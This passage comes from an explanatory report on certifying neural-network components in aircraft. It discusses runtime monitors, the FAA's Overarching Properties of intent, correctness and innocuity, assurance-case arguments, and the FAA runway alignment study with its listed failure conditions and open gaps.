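Rushby proposes moving part of the certification argument into the aircraft. Engineers would write the argument as a theorem that certain assumptions and the design together imply that the aircraft is safe. The aircraft would then check whichever of those assumptions it can during operation. In the runway example, it could measure the correction it achieves in an ordinary turn. If the result were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the monitor could recalculate its threshold before the aircraft came near the edge.

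Rushby would also monitor for behaviour that never occurred in testing. Such behaviour may be harmless, so the best response may be to record it for engineers to study later.

Rushby argues that checks at run time could be more credible than the same analysis at design time. Designers have to anticipate every state the aircraft might reach, while a program on board needs to check only the states the aircraft could reach from its present one, perhaps only for the next few seconds. Rushby adds that if software adapts in flight, some of its verification should be done in flight too. These checks would supplement the work done before approval, and could include only automated calculations, not human judgements.

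However, the calculations can be too slow to finish before the aircraft leaves the runway, which makes the proof useless. Jäger and colleagues therefore do most of the work in advance. Analysing each simple controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but each decision on the robot then took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period. This speed is possible only for conditions analysed beforehand, which cannot include unforeseen damage.

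Rushby considers a design in which a certified controller keeps an adaptive one within limits in normal flight, but lets it act without them as a last resort if the aircraft is badly damaged. Something would have to decide when to remove the limits, so Rushby's earlier objection to switching controllers after damage still applies. Rushby is more hopeful in a 2009 paper on safety cases, which proposes that monitors derived from the safety argument could provide a certifiable way to enter an adaptive mode. Such a monitor would give evaluators a definite condition to examine, such as a measured correction below 0.1, but they would still have little evidence about how the aircraft would fly after the switch, because that depends on the damage.

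## Arguing that what is unintended is harmless

A trusted monitor blocks particular kinds of harm, but the applicant still has to convince an authority that the component cannot cause any others. A working group convened by the FAA has proposed making this the main question. The applicant could then keep functionality that no requirement calls for by showing that its effects are acceptable.

The spoiler program has an unexplained input, Bench_Test. Under DO-178C, the developers would have to remove it or write a requirement for it. Under the proposal, they could leave it in if they showed that nothing on the aircraft can set it to true. This would suit neural networks, because nobody can find the unwanted functionality in them and delete it.

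### The three Overarching Properties

The idea began at an FAA workshop in December 2015, where specialists from industry and government tried to condense the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems into a small set. The following September they presented three Overarching Properties to the public. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) reports that reactions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". *Overarching Properties*, by the consultancy Patmos Engineering, lists training, consistency, oversight and actual cost savings among the concerns.

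Holloway, a member of the working group, gives the version the group settled on in April 2019. The quoted phrases are the group's.

| Property | What must be true | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The "defined intended behavior" must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior" | The requirements are right |
| Correctness | The "implementation" must be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions" | The product meets them |
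| Innocuity | "Any part of the implementation" that the defined intended behaviour does not require must have "no unacceptable impact" | Anything extra does no harm |

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including anything the safety assessment and regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Foreseeable conditions are all known conditions, normal and abnormal, so correctness does not cover unknown ones.

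A product can have one of the working group's properties without another. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. SRI's *assurance cases*, a commentary from a research institute, attributes the crashes to the function's conception and design, and notes that the software apparently met its requirements. In the working group's terms, MCAS had correctness but lacked intent.

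Holloway gives two reasons for not banning everything extra. A manufacturer may want to reuse an existing product but need only part of it. Developers also add requirements of their own during design, and innocuity gives some extra assurance that these do no harm.

The properties describe only the finished product, whereas DO-178C's objectives specify what to produce and check during development. An applicant may establish the properties in any order, and they do not mention tests, code coverage or low-level requirements. The applicant must still define and follow a process, assign development assurance levels, and explain how any intermediate descriptions of the design agree with one another.

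This flexibility gives the applicant and the authority more to negotiate. Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that existing standards set the objectives in advance, so the two sides discuss only how the applicant will meet them. With the Overarching Properties, the applicant must also propose the objectives and justify them. Holloway suggests that a newcomer could start by proposing to follow an existing standard such as DO-178C.

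### Claims, evidence and reasoning

An applicant would present this justification in an assurance case. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) quotes a definition of such a case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended in a defined environment.

Suppose an applicant claims that a runway detector is reliable enough for landing and offers as evidence a log of 10,000 test images without an error. For the log to support the claim, the applicant must also argue that the images resemble what the camera will record in service, that the developers kept them out of training, and that the aircraft can tolerate an error rate of up to 0.03%, which such a test cannot rule out. Each of these premises needs its own evidence. Once the applicant has written them down, an evaluator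 can dispute them one at a time.

Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, regard the argument as the core of an assurance case, which may also contain documents and other material. They see its main use as helping the applicant and the authority negotiate an agreement.

### A short innocuity argument

The speed-command component described earlier commands up to 100 knots too much for readings between 10 and 10.02. Suppose nobody knows about this spike. The developers pass the component's output through a conventional program, a limiter, which lets the command change by at most 1 knot per second and alerts the pilot if no command arrives. They claim that nothing the component does beyond its requirements can endanger the aircraft, and they offer three premises:

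1. The only dangerous effects the component can have are a sudden jump in the command and the loss of the command.
2. The limiter, as specified, makes both effects harmless.
3. The limiter works as specified.

If all three premises are true, the claim follows whatever the network contains. The argument even covers the spike during the 1,000-second descent described earlier. The reading falls by 0.1 every second, so it crosses the narrow band in 0.2 seconds, and the limiter lets the command rise by no more than 0.2 knots in that time.

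Now suppose the reading sticks at 10.01. The command climbs by 1 knot every second, and after 100 seconds it is 100 knots too high. The limiter has worked as specified, but the developers' list of dangerous effects left out a wrong command that persists.

The premise most likely to fail is that this list is complete. Developers can test a limiter, but no test can show that nothing is missing from the list. They can reduce the risk of omissions by using categories that cover every case. For instance, a command is either missing or present, a command that is present is either right or wrong, and a wrong command is either brief or lasting. The limiter would then need a way to recognise a lasting error, such as an independent monitor.

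### The FAA's runway alignment study

A team led by GE has developed such arguments for neural networks in a series of studies for the FAA. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, began with a level D system that monitors the backup battery for a flight recorder. They had difficulty with the definition of innocuity because it refers to parts of the implementation, and nobody can say which parts of a network its requirements call for.

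They therefore based their argument on the network's failures instead of its parts. The safety assessment must identify every failure of the network that could have an unacceptable impact, and the network's requirements must mitigate each one. If the network then meets its requirements, no part of it can have an unacceptable impact. Paul and colleagues called this an "ad-hoc solution".

In July 2026 the FAA published the team's study of a level A system as report TC-26/20, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Level A is above the limit in the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025).

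The hypothetical system keeps the aircraft's nose aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown, while the aircraft slows to a stop. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images, and a neural network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three units' estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team assumed level A because a failure could be catastrophic whether or not a person can override the autopilot.

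The network is small and works on images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Its makers trained it on 179,327 simulated images and tested it on another 26,396. All the images show one runway from a camera on the right wing, although the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The network's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in any of the three daytime conditions.

The team identified six failure conditions:

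| Where | Failure condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception units together | Loss of correction data | The flight management system may be unable to work out the path to the centreline |
| Perception units together | Hazardously misleading correction data | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
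| One network | Robustness failure | Noise, tilt or stretching that was absent from the training images leads to a wrong estimate |
| One network | Out-of-distribution input | A change such as a sensor update makes the images unfamiliar, the filter rejects them, and the network produces nothing |

The filter works as intended when it rejects an out-of-distribution image, but if all three filters reject their images at once, the aircraft loses its steering data.

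The team wrote separate premises for each property. The premises for intent require correct, complete and verifiable requirements, and development data that suit the operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples. They also require a way to prevent use of the model outside its intended scope. The premises for correctness cover the training process and the tests. The tests must cover both the trained network and the version on the aircraft's computer, and must use separate data from the developers' own.

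The argument for innocuity requires that the safety assessment identify every failure condition of the component and that requirements mitigate each one. The team counts any output that could contribute to harm as a failure condition. This includes a wrong answer to an ordinary image, because no network is always right.

That definition required a change to the 2023 argument. A network cannot detect that its answer to a new image is wrong, so a requirement on the network alone cannot mitigate the error. The team therefore allowed requirements on downstream equipment to count as mitigation, and gave the system three perception units instead of one. If all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce that it cannot determine the aircraft's lateral position. Another requirement is that the training data include all known variations, other than deliberate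 attacks, that could affect the network's output.

These requirements leave gaps. Developers cannot include variations they don't know about. If three networks with similar training make the same mistake, they will agree and there will be no announcement. Detection also takes time. If the system runs at ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline would drift about 2 metres before the announcement. If nobody is on board, another system then has to respond. The team offered the three units only as a simple illustration and did not assess the quality of the training-data requirement.

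As in the speed-command example, the innocuity argument depends on a complete list. The team states that its six failure conditions are not exhaustive, and adds in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified every failure condition for a nondeterministic system in a real environment.

The study sets out what an applicant would have to show but does not supply the evidence for this system. The argument relies on a filter for unusual images, but the team does not yet know how to define such images well enough to design an effective one. The study also leaves open how to quantify a network's probability of failure, test efficiently whether data represent complex conditions, and detect a network's failures in operation. The team writes that several questions need answers before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

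### Harm as a separate matter from correctness

In their 2024 report for NASA, Agogino and colleagues also separate harmlessness from correctness. They ask whether a learned component contributes correctly and consistently to the system's functions and, separately, whether it contributes to any failure condition of the aircraft.

Whether a component meets its accuracy requirement is a separate question from whether it is safe. Suppose a network must estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline to within 0.3 metres. A network that is usually wrong by half a metre fails the requirement but may never endanger an aircraft on a wide runway. One that is accurate on all but one landing in 100,000 could easily pass its accuracy tests and still steer an aircraft off the runway.

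Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a record from development together with a verifiable statement, such as a test log and the statement that no position error in it exceeds 1 metre. They want evidence about the requirements, the data, the choice and design of the model, its performance before and after conversion to aircraft software, and its integration into the larger system.

The report covers only frozen networks trained by supervised learning. An applicant could use it to choose the kinds of evidence for an innocuity argument, but it does not cover how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality.

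### Objections and replies

People who write an argument for their own product want the argument to succeed. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have built a limiter may list only the failures that a limiter can handle. A well-written argument could also mislead readers by focusing their attention on the premises it contains rather than on any that are missing.

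One remedy is to record doubts alongside the argument. Daw and Holloway call them defeaters, meaning gaps, weaknesses or counterarguments. They want reviewers and authorities to look for defeaters by hand while a technology is new. A defeater for the speed-command argument might be "The list omits persistent errors". The developers would have to answer it, perhaps by adding an independent check on speed, or leave it open for the evaluator to see. The runway alignment study cites Späth and colleagues (2025), who used defeaters in arguments about three machine-learning systems.

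Recording doubts helps only if someone is willing to raise them, which is a reason to have people outside the development team challenge the argument. The GE-led team expects an applicant's plan to be as detailed as one for DO-178C, which states how much independence certain objectives need at each level. Independent reviewers can still miss what the developers missed, especially if both work from the same safety assessment.

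Evaluators may also judge arguments inconsistently. Two evaluators can easily agree on whether the tests executed every statement in a program, but they may disagree about whether a list of failures is complete. Holloway concedes that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are "not foolproof" and can be difficult even for experienced people. The main remedy so far is training. Wasson and Holloway provide worked examples and exercises, and the FAA's research plans (2022) include training for certification engineers. DO-178C also requires judgement, but evaluators have decades of precedent to guide them in applying it.

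*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* raises the related objection that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, so that the properties can apply to technologies that have no standard yet. They list 14 case studies, five of which involve AI. The list is good evidence that engineers can write these arguments, but Daw and Holloway do not report that any of them led to an approval.

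For the battery monitor, Daw and Holloway report that the engineers established innocuity even though unrepresentative data kept them from fully establishing intent and correctness. This result is hard to reconcile with the argument Paul and colleagues published in 2023, in which innocuity depended on the network meeting its requirements.

A more basic objection is that nobody can call an effect acceptable before knowing what it is. Supporters can answer that safety engineers classify effects on the aircraft, not their causes inside a component, so they can decide that a brief error of 0.2 knots is harmless without knowing which weights might produce it. This answer is convincing for a component with a few outputs, if other equipment limits the effect of each one. It is weaker for a component that describes everything around the aircraft, because engineers would have to foresee every harmful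 combination of errors in that description, and would again have to show that they had missed nothing.

Holloway acknowledges that nobody has proved that the three properties are enough to justify approval. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the definitions already rule out most dangerous products. It is harder to find out whether a real product has the properties.

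The properties also assume that the stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want. Applicants must state this assumption but need not justify it. The assumption is doubtful for learned components that rely on training data in place of complete requirements.

### Whether authorities accept the approach

As of July 2026, the Overarching Properties were not an established means of compliance. The runway alignment study, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, describes the FAA and NASA as still considering them as the basis for one. The FAA does not treat DO-178C as the only acceptable means, so an applicant could propose the Overarching Properties for a particular project, but would have to persuade the agency to accept them.

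The two authorities have also worked with industry on a general route for recognising alternatives to DO-178C. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) proposes that a working group compare a published standard or method with 20 criteria and identify any gaps. The authorities could then recognise the alternative in official guidance.

The task force does not expect officials to apply the criteria in individual projects, because this "may lead to a non-standardized assessment and outcome". The same concern applies to the Overarching Properties. They would also fit this route poorly, because they describe a finished product, while the criteria describe development processes. Someone would first have to turn the properties into a published method that a working group could assess.
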